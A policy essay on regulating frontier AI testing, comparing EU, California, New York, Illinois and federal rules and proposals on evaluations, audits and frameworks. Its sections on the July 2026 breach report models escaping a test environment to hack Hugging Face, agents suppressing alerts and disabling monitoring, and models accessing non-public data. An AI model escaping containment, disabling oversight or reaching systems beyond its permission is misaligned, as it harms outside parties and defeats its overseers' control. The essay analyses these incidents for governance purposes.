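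A provider can change its limits, but it must record how and why in a log and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year, it must also review whether its framework is adequate and list any times it did not follow the framework. The framework must include a forecast of when the provider will build a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might write such a framework, drawing mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53.

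Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Under the Code, the provider makes this determination, and the AI Office examines whether the provider's criteria, evidence and reasoning were good enough. New York's repealed ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk was similar, but the state's Attorney General could have asked a court to judge the risk for itself.

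### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, providers may rely on the Code until a harmonised standard is available. A provider that follows the standard then gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law assumes it has met the duties the standard covers unless the Commission shows otherwise. A provider that follows the Code gets no such presumption.

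A standard could change the type of testing duty without amending Article 55. If it named an exam, a harness and a number of attempts, it would supply the "standardised protocols" and make the duty prescriptive in practice, since few companies would give up the presumption of conformity to use another method. If it fixed an acceptable gap between the provider's score and an independent team's, it would set a measurable standard for test quality. It could also describe a good risk-management process, which would add little to the Code.

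For now this is speculation, because the EU does not appear to have published a harmonised standard for Article 55 by December 2026. Standards for high-risk AI systems, which the Act treats separately, are also late. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cited the "delayed preparation of standards" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review reported. Article 55 had already taken effect before its standards were ready.

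The delay matters less for general-purpose models, because the Code already covers much of what a standard would. Its drafters wanted the AI Office to keep adding guidance as the technology develops, which would be quicker than agreeing on a new standard. But guidance from the office that enforces the duty gives a provider less legal certainty than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

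### A provider that has not signed

Companies do not have to sign the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can show compliance by other appropriate methods. They can also sign part of it. The Commission page lists xAI as a signatory to the safety and security chapter.

A provider that neither follows the Code nor complies with a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Under Article 55, it must still run state-of-the-art evaluations and adversarial tests, but it does not have to do so in the way the Code specifies. For example, it need not hire outside evaluators if it can convince the Commission that its internal testing was just as good.

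In practice, the Code will probably influence these providers as well. The Commission needs some basis for judging whether an alternative is adequate, and the most detailed one available is the Code, which it has already endorsed. The obvious way for a non-signatory to prepare its case is to go through the Code measure by measure and explain each difference. A non-signatory would find the plain run as hard to defend as a signatory would, because it falls short of the Act's own wording.

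Refusing to sign the Code may still make sense, because a signatory takes on a long list of specific promises and officials can easily notice when it breaks one. A company that doesn't sign has fewer promises to break, but it doesn't know in advance which methods the Commission will accept. This is the usual trade-off between a rule and a principle, except that here each company can choose between them.

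### High-risk systems: a pass mark that the provider picks

The Act's high-risk category covers AI systems with specific, sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. The testing rules for this category look much more performance-based. Article 9 requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds appropriate to the system's intended purpose, then test the system against them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

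A company that sells software for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays might decide before testing that the software must find at least 90% of cases, and that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above that figure. If the software then detects pneumonia in 920 of 1,000 patients who have it, or 92%, the interval runs from about 90.3% to 93.7%, and the software passes. With only 300 patients and the same 92%, the lower end would be about 89%, and the software would fail.

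Article 9 is better described as a management-based duty to set and meet one's own performance standard than as a performance-based rule, because the legislature requires only that the threshold be appropriate. The company chose the 90% itself, and if it had chosen 80%, the software would have passed both times. The test still has features typical of a performance-based rule, since it sets a number, produces a pass or a fail, and leaves the company completely free in how it builds the software. Article 9 would become an ordinary performance-based rule if a harmonised standard specified the figure.

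Article 15 is closer to a performance-based duty, because software that is too inaccurate violates it however carefully the company planned. But the duty is loosely defined, like the rule that plants beside a railway must not block the view. If radiologists routinely find 90% of cases, a regulator could object to software that finds 80%, but the company might reply that its software is cheaper and only gives a second opinion.

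The requirement to define thresholds beforehand prevents the company from loosening them after it sees its result. The Code has no equally clear rule for general-purpose models. A signatory that saw a score of 55% could raise its threshold from 50% to 60% before releasing the model, although it would have to explain the change to the AI Office.

Legislators could not simply extend Article 9's method to general-purpose models, because a threshold can be appropriate only in relation to some purpose. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies. Pneumonia software has a specified use, but no provider intends its model to help with a weapon. The Code therefore starts from scenarios of harm.

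A new paragraph in Article 2 allows the Commission to limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to high-risk AI in certain products if another EU safety law gives equal or better protection. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. If the other law contains fixed test limits, the duty for those products could become more performance-based.

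### How Coglianese and Crum read the Act

Coglianese and Crum regard the Act as partly a set of guardrails but, for high-risk systems, mainly as a leash, because Article 9 treats risk management as a "continuous iterative process" over a system's whole life. The guardrails they identify include Article 5, which bans uses such as social scoring by governments, and Article 10, which sets requirements for the statistical properties of training data.

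Their reading of Article 9 is convincing, because the provider identifies the risks and picks the thresholds. Article 10 is less rigid than they suggest. It calls for "appropriate" statistical properties, so the provider has to work out what its data should look like, much as it has to work out what level of accuracy is appropriate under Article 15.

They do not discuss Article 55 or the Code, but most of the Code fits their idea of a leash. They also accept that a regulator can add specific rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis hotline when someone asks about self-harm. The Code's fixed deadlines and required contents for reports are such rules. The elicitation standard is harder to classify. Like a leash, it leaves the method to the provider, but it does not let the provider decide how good the test has to be.

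Article 5 has since become less like a guardrail. In July 2026 legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system has another purpose, the ban applies only when such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Under the recitals of the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider can hardly demonstrate that without testing, though the ban does not expressly require it. The recitals also allow for red-teaming to check compliance with the ban on child sexual abuse material, where national law permits it.

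## How developers have applied their own testing plans so far

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months and New York's requirements had not yet taken effect. The public record of how developers apply their own plans is therefore short, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

### Frameworks that leave out the numbers

At least 12 companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously. Many do not explicitly connect a model's capabilities to real-world effects. A developer might write that a model with expert-level virology skills needs more safeguards without explaining how much danger those skills would create.

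*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks just before SB 53 took effect. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%. The assessors found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. That vagueness has also been a legal problem since January 2026, because California can penalise a developer for breaking its framework only if it can identify a broken promise.

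These scores measure how far frameworks fall short of the assessors' ideal. A framework could score 18% and still satisfy SB 53, which sets no standard of quality. The 54% figure is more informative because it suggests that a typical developer could triple its score without devising any new practices.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the same month, found that companies' practices fell short of the EU's Code of Practice. Its reviewers also thought binding Chinese rules on content labelling and incident reporting gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability on some indicators. The next edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But these still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and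 genuinely independent audits. The timing suggests the laws encouraged developers to write more, although the companies might have done so anyway.

A rule requiring developers to state the test and score behind each threshold would have filled this gap. Under a performance-based rule, the regulator would have set the score itself, if it could justify one.

### The tests behind a "High" rating

A developer's release report can be much more precise than its framework. OpenAI's framework defines "High" cybersecurity capability in words, as the ability to remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February with a new coding model, describes the three tests OpenAI chose to represent this threshold: professional hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications, and attacks on a simulated network.

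GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI did not regard that as proof that the model warranted a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a real target. It treated the model as High anyway because it could not rule out that rating.

The card also gives the kinds of details that the full prescriptive clause for the virology exam would have fixed by law. OpenAI ran the model on each hacking puzzle 16 times and measured whether it would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. For the web-application test, OpenAI averaged the single-attempt success rate over three runs to measure consistency. It ran only 34 of the 40 web challenges because of technical problems. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on them and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance.

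For biology, OpenAI counts refusals as correct when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. If 40 of the 124 questions the model got wrong in the plain run of the virology exam were refusals, counting them as correct would raise the score from 38% to 58%. This is an easy way to stop refusals from hiding an ability, but it does not measure what better tools or fine-tuning would add. OpenAI also ran one test on laboratory protocols without web browsing so that the model could not look up the answers. The result may understate what a user with a browser could achieve.

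A prescriptive rule might have changed little about how OpenAI tested this model. It would mainly have affected later models and other developers. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to repeat these tests, or to report them in the same detail, unless OpenAI commits to doing so in its framework.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53. The framework calls for extra safeguards to prevent models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

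OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the system card had clarified it. OpenAI's proxy tests and internal experts indicated that the model lacked this autonomy, but the company conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the wording ambiguous.

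The two sides mainly disagree about what OpenAI had promised. SB 53 does not specify who interprets an unclear framework, so a court would have to decide. If the court agreed with the Midas Project, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might not protect it, because the good-faith exemption in the text at Public.Law covers a developer's statements, not its duty to comply with the framework. If a court considered OpenAI's clarification a material change to the framework, OpenAI would also have had to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days, by about 7 March.

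California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action over this allegation appears to have followed. The only established facts are that OpenAI rated the model High, released it, and interpreted its framework more narrowly than its critics did.

A prescriptive rule requiring specified safeguards for every model with a High cyber rating could have settled this dispute, because OpenAI's theory about autonomy would have been irrelevant. But OpenAI gave the rating as a precaution, and automatic, expensive requirements would have given it a reason to rate the model lower. Linking the safeguards to a pass on all three tests would have reduced that incentive, though OpenAI would still have chosen how to run the tests.

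A performance-based limit on autonomy would have helped less, because the two sides would have argued about the measurement instead. METR later had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which shows that such an argument could last a long time.

### Changing the pledge to pause

Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Future of Life Institute still credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and strong elicitation in some of its tests, but urges it to reverse changes in version 3.0.

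SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing the changed text and a justification would have fallen in late March. The change was public in February, so Anthropic met the deadline for the text. The law sets no standard for the justification, and a company's wish to keep up with its competitors is probably enough. The duty applies only to the document that serves as the company's SB 53 framework, so a developer can change a separate voluntary policy without meeting these conditions.

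OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained a similar pledge for models at its highest level of danger, "Critical". The company would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards" for that level, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). Calvin says OpenAI must implement these safeguards before it continues. The quoted wording is weaker than Calvin's description, because OpenAI could specify a standard and resume work before meeting it.

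In August OpenAI partly acted on this pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical. OpenAI had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also stopped much of its research on Astra and on cybersecurity until it could meet a tougher security standard.

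This did not halt all development, but OpenAI had only preliminary evidence, so the pledge may not have applied in full. The episode is the best evidence so far that a developer's own threshold can restrain it, even to its real disadvantage. However, one of OpenAI's test runs had led to a serious breach the month before, which may also have influenced its decision. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the breach, but that the breach had underscored their urgency (Fortune, 2026).

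OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Whether SB 53 governs the new version depends on which document counts as the company's legal framework. In February Nolan described the Preparedness Framework's commitments as legally binding in California, but in July she called the document voluntary. Both descriptions could be right, because in May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties. If the Frontier Governance Framework omits the pledge to halt, California may be unable to enforce the pledge as part of the company's legal framework.

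If a statute had required a pause above a fixed level of danger, neither company could have weakened the requirement by editing its own policy. The statute would also have addressed Anthropic's concern about competitors, at least those the law covered. But the legislature would have needed a measurable definition of that level, and the July breach showed that OpenAI was far from having one.

### The breach of July 2026

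In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed that month that it had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. The models escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

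Several safety advocates told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this, but he saw how OpenAI might argue otherwise. The definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical. Outsiders could not tell from the framework whether a model that had hacked a real company had reached that level.

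The test itself caused the harm. Reducing a model's refusals is an ordinary way to elicit its capabilities, and the EU's Code would call for something similar. A law that required stronger elicitation but not containment could make such accidents more likely.

A prescriptive rule on monitoring would probably have made the biggest difference. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Yet OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI therefore had a suitable tool but was not using it where the models had the fewest restrictions. If the law had required developers to monitor every agent they test with reduced safeguards, and to stop the test after an alert, OpenAI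 would probably have noticed the attack sooner, provided someone was on duty to respond.

According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, so the idea of such a rule was hardly new, though one is easy to design after the event. Cost is a more plausible reason for the omission. OpenAI has since made a detailed form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. A monitoring rule could also become outdated. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

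A performance-based rule might have prohibited agents under test from entering outside systems without permission. OpenAI would clearly have violated such a rule, however its framework defined "Critical". The prospect of a penalty might have led the company to secure its tests better, but a regulator could have confirmed the violation only after the harm had occurred. A certification test for the testing environment would not necessarily have helped, because the models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about.

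IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also alleges OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. A duty to suspend testing after the first unauthorised access could have prevented the July attack, but only if OpenAI knew about the June incident in time. The complaint alleges that the company "ignored or missed" warning signs in the weeks before the attack. If it missed them, the duty would have had no effect without monitoring.

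### A lawsuit based on older law

California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November 2026. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance harms a community or a considerable number of people. Apart from the ban on fraud, these are mostly general duties on the National Academies' grid. SB 53 never had a ban on unreasonable risk like the one New York deleted from its own law, but California's lawyers are now asking a court to make a similar judgement. They argue that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

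The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That failure could itself violate SB 53 if the policies were part of OpenAI's framework, but in the complaint's introduction the state uses it to argue that the company's public assurances were misleading. The state could still argue that a breach of SB 53 was an "unlawful" practice.

The state has not explained why it relied on the older laws, but one reason may be the remedies it is seeking. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations, one for each of the roughly 80 times OpenAI said it had lost control of agents during testing, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state also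 wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order it to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. If the court agreed, it would turn a broad general duty into a prescriptive rule, though one that bound only OpenAI.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic lent this some support when it disclosed after the breach that its own models had entered real systems during evaluations. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims. If the problem is common to the industry, that may help OpenAI in court, but it is also a reason to impose the same containment rule on every developer. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. One expert told Fortune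 (2026) that this request could also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

Outsiders made both disputes public, a watchdog group in February and the victim of the attack in July. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state complains that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A prescriptive rule about which test records a developer must keep and hand over would have left less room for disagreement about what OpenAI owed the state.

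The European Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under Article 55 by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power to do so. The July breach might be a difficult case because the AI Act excludes testing done before a model reaches the market. That exclusion could cover OpenAI's work on the unreleased model but is less likely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released.

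## Whether testing duties should become more specific

OpenAI's two disputes in 2026 were about which safeguards a "High" rating called for and how closely to watch models being tested. California had left both choices to the company. Legislators could make such choices themselves by writing more specific duties, but someone would have to know enough to write them well.

### Principles first, rules later

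Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin with high-level principles, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. They say regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor developers' compliance, and governments should urgently build the expertise to assess it. As best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity, the duties should become more like rules.

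The starting principle is a general duty on the National Academies' grid, but Schuett and colleagues pair it with much more oversight than SB 53 or the RAISE Act provides. They want regulators to have the power to correct a developer's practices, and they suggest that some officials could work permanently in developers' offices, as American inspectors do in meat plants. California and New York adopted the flexibility without most of the supervision, and New York repealed its general duty, so this argument does not support the two state laws as they stand.

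Schuett and colleagues also think that some duties can be made specific sooner than others. Reporting duties can already be quite specific, because it is fairly clear what governments need to know and developers have reasons to withhold it. For protection against misuse, standards bodies could set performance-based objectives, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). But they want duties to evaluate models to stay abstract at every level, including in voluntary standards, mainly because the best way to elicit a model's abilities varies from one model to another and the developer's staff know their own model best.

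Experts agree much more about whether to test than about how. In a 2023 survey that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98% of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance agreed that leading laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities. A legislature could therefore require testing, as the EU has done, well before it could specify a good test.

### Seven assumptions, checked against 2026

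The recommendations depend on seven assumptions:

- The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still nascent.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at setting detailed rules.
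- Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. They also admit that poor incentives could be a reason for either approach, since a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also find ways around a rule. Few people dispute the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and that regulators lack information, but the other four are easier to contest.

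The evidence is mixed on whether testing practices are still nascent. METR could not robustly measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and GPT-6 Astra's puzzle score depended heavily on the harness. A statute that had specified either measurement would have become outdated. But testers already know that they should remove refusals, save full transcripts and monitor an agent whose safeguards they have reduced, and none of these practices requires a mature science of measurement.

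Developers have the best staff and the fullest access to their models, and OpenAI's discovery of two settings that tripled Sol's puzzle score is the kind of improvement Schuett and colleagues expect from them. The Hugging Face breach shows that these advantages are not enough, because OpenAI had a monitoring tool it was not using. A rule can require a company to use safeguards it has already developed.

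Outsiders can also improve testing, though the developer often bears the cost. METR investigated the breach using about $400,000 in AI model credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on state senator Jerry McNerney's website. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

Schuett and colleagues' argument about regulators' ability to judge is strongest when the question is whether a plan is complete. The assessors who scored twelve frameworks in 2025 found many gaps without having to write one themselves. The argument is weaker for thresholds, because an official who knew enough to judge a developer's threshold could also write one into a rule. No regulator appears to have publicly judged whether a frontier developer's thresholds are adequate, so there is little direct evidence as of 2026.

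Large developers can probably cope with uncertainty about their duties because of their size, as Schuett and colleagues argue. But uncertainty also makes enforcement harder for regulators. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own framework "ambiguous", and that ambiguity made it harder for California to prove a violation. A vague duty can therefore suit a wealthy company better than a clear duty would.

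### The case for rules now and the case for waiting

Supporters of earlier rules can point out that Schuett and colleagues set no date or test for moving from principles to rules, so a developer that benefits from a flexible duty can keep arguing that the science is too immature for specific rules. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that American nuclear regulation largely moved in the other direction, with in-house experts writing concrete rules first and the regime becoming more principle-based later. An AI regulator could likewise start with a few rules and revise them as it learned.

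Procedures are the obvious place to start. Regulators can require developers to monitor every agent they test with reduced safeguards without knowing how test scores relate to attacks. Schuett and colleagues say that rules might be preferable where adequate measures exist and policymakers can specify them. In 2024 they did not think these conditions were generally met, but the July breach is strong evidence that monitoring meets them.

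The case for flexibility is strongest for the tests themselves. An outdated elicitation method can make a dangerous model look safe. If the law required that method, a developer that followed it would have a legal excuse for the result, and developers would have less reason to invest in better methods. Coglianese and Crum object to fixed rules because AI is varied and changeable. If that remained true in ten years, their objection would still apply, so it gives little reason to expect a general move to fixed rules.

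These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because one is mostly about procedures and the other is mostly about exams and harnesses. They do conflict over thresholds. Nobody has good evidence for setting a threshold at 50% rather than 60%, but waiting for better evidence leaves the choice to the company that wants to release the model.

### What the current measures would change

Most of the proposed reforms concern auditors. Auditing developers against their own frameworks makes those frameworks easier to enforce, but developers still decide what the frameworks contain. Minimum standards would limit that freedom. The table lists each measure's status in early December 2026, as far as public records show.

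| Measure | Status | Main change | Effect on the type of testing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Yearly independent audit | None |
| New York S10373 and A11636 | Bills in committee | Yearly check against the developer's own framework | None |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 2028 | State designates expert auditors, whom developers need not use | None |
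| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by January 2029 | AI auditors must register | None |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft from June 2026 | Audit every six months against the developer's own framework | None |
| New York S10456 | Bill in committee | Minimum standards for frameworks | Depends on the standards, but could change it |

A duty to hire an auditor is prescriptive, because the developer must hire one regardless of how its model scores. The last column describes the duty to test, which stays management-based if the auditor only checks whether the developer kept its promises.

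### Audits against the developer's own promises

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors must be independent and suitably experienced, and developers must give them all the materials they need (DLA Piper, 2026).

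Commentators differ in how they describe what the audit covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini refers to compliance with the Act's framework requirements, while NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) refers to compliance with the companies' "own standards". Under Wilson Sonsini's description, an auditor could also object that a framework omits a required topic. Neither description suggests that the auditor would decide whether a threshold is low enough. A developer that promised to test only with plain prompts, did so and reported 38% could pass.

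An audit would catch a developer that promised ten attempts per question and made one. Suppose, using invented figures, that audits raise the chance of catching a broken promise from 5% to 80%. Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), so the maximum expected penalty would rise from $50,000 to $800,000. That is still far less than the $20 million that the developer in the earlier example saves by ignoring its plan.

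The audit may matter beyond Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the similar laws in Illinois, California and New York amount to a de facto national standard. If a developer uses one framework in all three states, an Illinois auditor who finds that the developer didn't follow it has probably also found a violation of California's law, and of New York's once its duties begin.

New York's S10373 would require a similar audit there. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in May 2026, and an Assembly bill with the same text, A11636, followed in July. Under the bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), a verifier would report each year on four matters:

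- whether the developer complied with its framework, and any instances where it did not;
- where the framework needs more clarity or detail so that verifiers can better assess compliance;
- whether the developer's redactions were lawful;
- whether its statements about catastrophic risk conflict with the verifier's findings.

The check on public statements could have been useful at OpenAI, which had told the public that it ran its hacking tests under constant oversight. The verifier could also criticise a vague framework, but the bill would not require the developer to rewrite it.

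Developers could choose any verifier at first, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. From 2029 they would have to use one accredited by DIGIT, the state office that administers the RAISE Act. The verifier would publish a summary, and officials could read the full report on request. The New York State Assembly (2026) version went to the Committee on Science and Technology, and neither bill appears to have moved further. New York's two-year legislative term ends on 31 December, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills in 2027.

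These audits could give developers a stronger reason to promise less, because a verifier would check every promise. A developer could replace "ten attempts per question" with "an appropriate number of attempts", test less thoroughly, and receive a cleaner report. A minimum testing standard would prevent this.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish, by January 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require a developer to use one or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat an audit that met the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

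From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone conducting an AI audit it covers to be on a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

Lawmakers had considered a more demanding version of SB 813. It would have created a state commission to set minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for auditors to apply, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted laws mainly serve Schuett and colleagues' aim of building capacity. They may give California a supply of competent auditors, but developers will not have to use them unless lawmakers amend SB 53.

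### The federal proposals

The strongest audit proposal came from Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months to check compliance with their own safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal AI testing office, would certify the auditors. The center would receive $100 million a year.

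Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that ignored its plan for 60 days could owe $60 million for a single violation. If it had an 80% chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would be $48 million, which is still more than it would save by avoiding the delay. The draft would therefore enforce developers' plans much more effectively than the state laws do, but developers would still decide what the plans contain. It would also freeze state laws on AI development, and both the freeze and the audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

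Seven weeks later, the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which was still pending in early December. Its original text would probably block S10373, but Trahan's proposed revision might not. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

### Minimum standards in New York's S10456

Gounardes introduced S10456 on the same day as his audit bill. It would order DIGIT to adopt regulations by 1 July 2028 requiring developers' frameworks to meet minimum standards "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (New York State Senate, 2026). DIGIT would have to consider industry best practices and other jurisdictions' laws, and consult academics, developers and campaigners. It would review the regulations every year and update them after scientific advances or serious incidents. The bill went to the Committee on Internet and Technology and,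 like the audit bills, will lapse at the end of December if it does not pass.

This bill would provide much of the authority that section 1429 of the RAISE Act seems to lack. DIGIT could require every framework to include a state virology exam. Because developers must comply with their own frameworks, they would have to run the exam, and the duty would become prescriptive. A rule requiring testing to match the best known elicitation would set a test-quality standard. If DIGIT capped the threshold at 50% and required filters to stop 99% of dangerous requests, it would add a performance-based rule.

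DIGIT might instead ask only for clearer descriptions, which would leave the duty management-based. Best practice is also a low standard, since a framework that combined every leading practice in use in 2025 would have scored only about half the available marks in the assessment of twelve companies.

S10456 adds no new penalty, but one may not be necessary, because New York can already penalise a developer that does not publish a "compliant document", and a framework below the minimum would probably not comply. The yearly review would reduce the problem of outdated tests, because ARC Prize releases new benchmarks about as often. DIGIT would still have to publish each change and consider comments before adopting it.

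### Private regulators with public goals

Governments could also license private companies to write and enforce the detailed rules. Clark and Hadfield call this a regulatory market. The government sets the outcomes that the rules must achieve, requires each developer to buy the services of a private regulator, and supervises the regulators. The regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper or better ways to achieve the outcomes. Clark and Hadfield distinguish this from self-regulation because the government, rather than the industry, sets the outcomes.

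Suppose the government decides that a model may raise volunteers' success in a laboratory-planning trial by at most 5 points over web search. One private regulator might use a standard exam to identify which models need a trial, while another might inspect each developer's testing plan and repeat some of its tests. The government's rule for the private regulators is performance-based, but their rules for developers could be of any type. A private regulator could also revise an outdated exam without waiting for a legislature.

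The government would still have to measure the outcome, which is as difficult here as under any performance-based rule. If it could not tell whether a private regulator was meeting the 5-point limit, developers could choose the most lenient regulator, as New Zealand's builders could with certifiers. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge the risk of capture and collusion, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as warnings. They find more hope in the private certification of medical devices and in British legal services.

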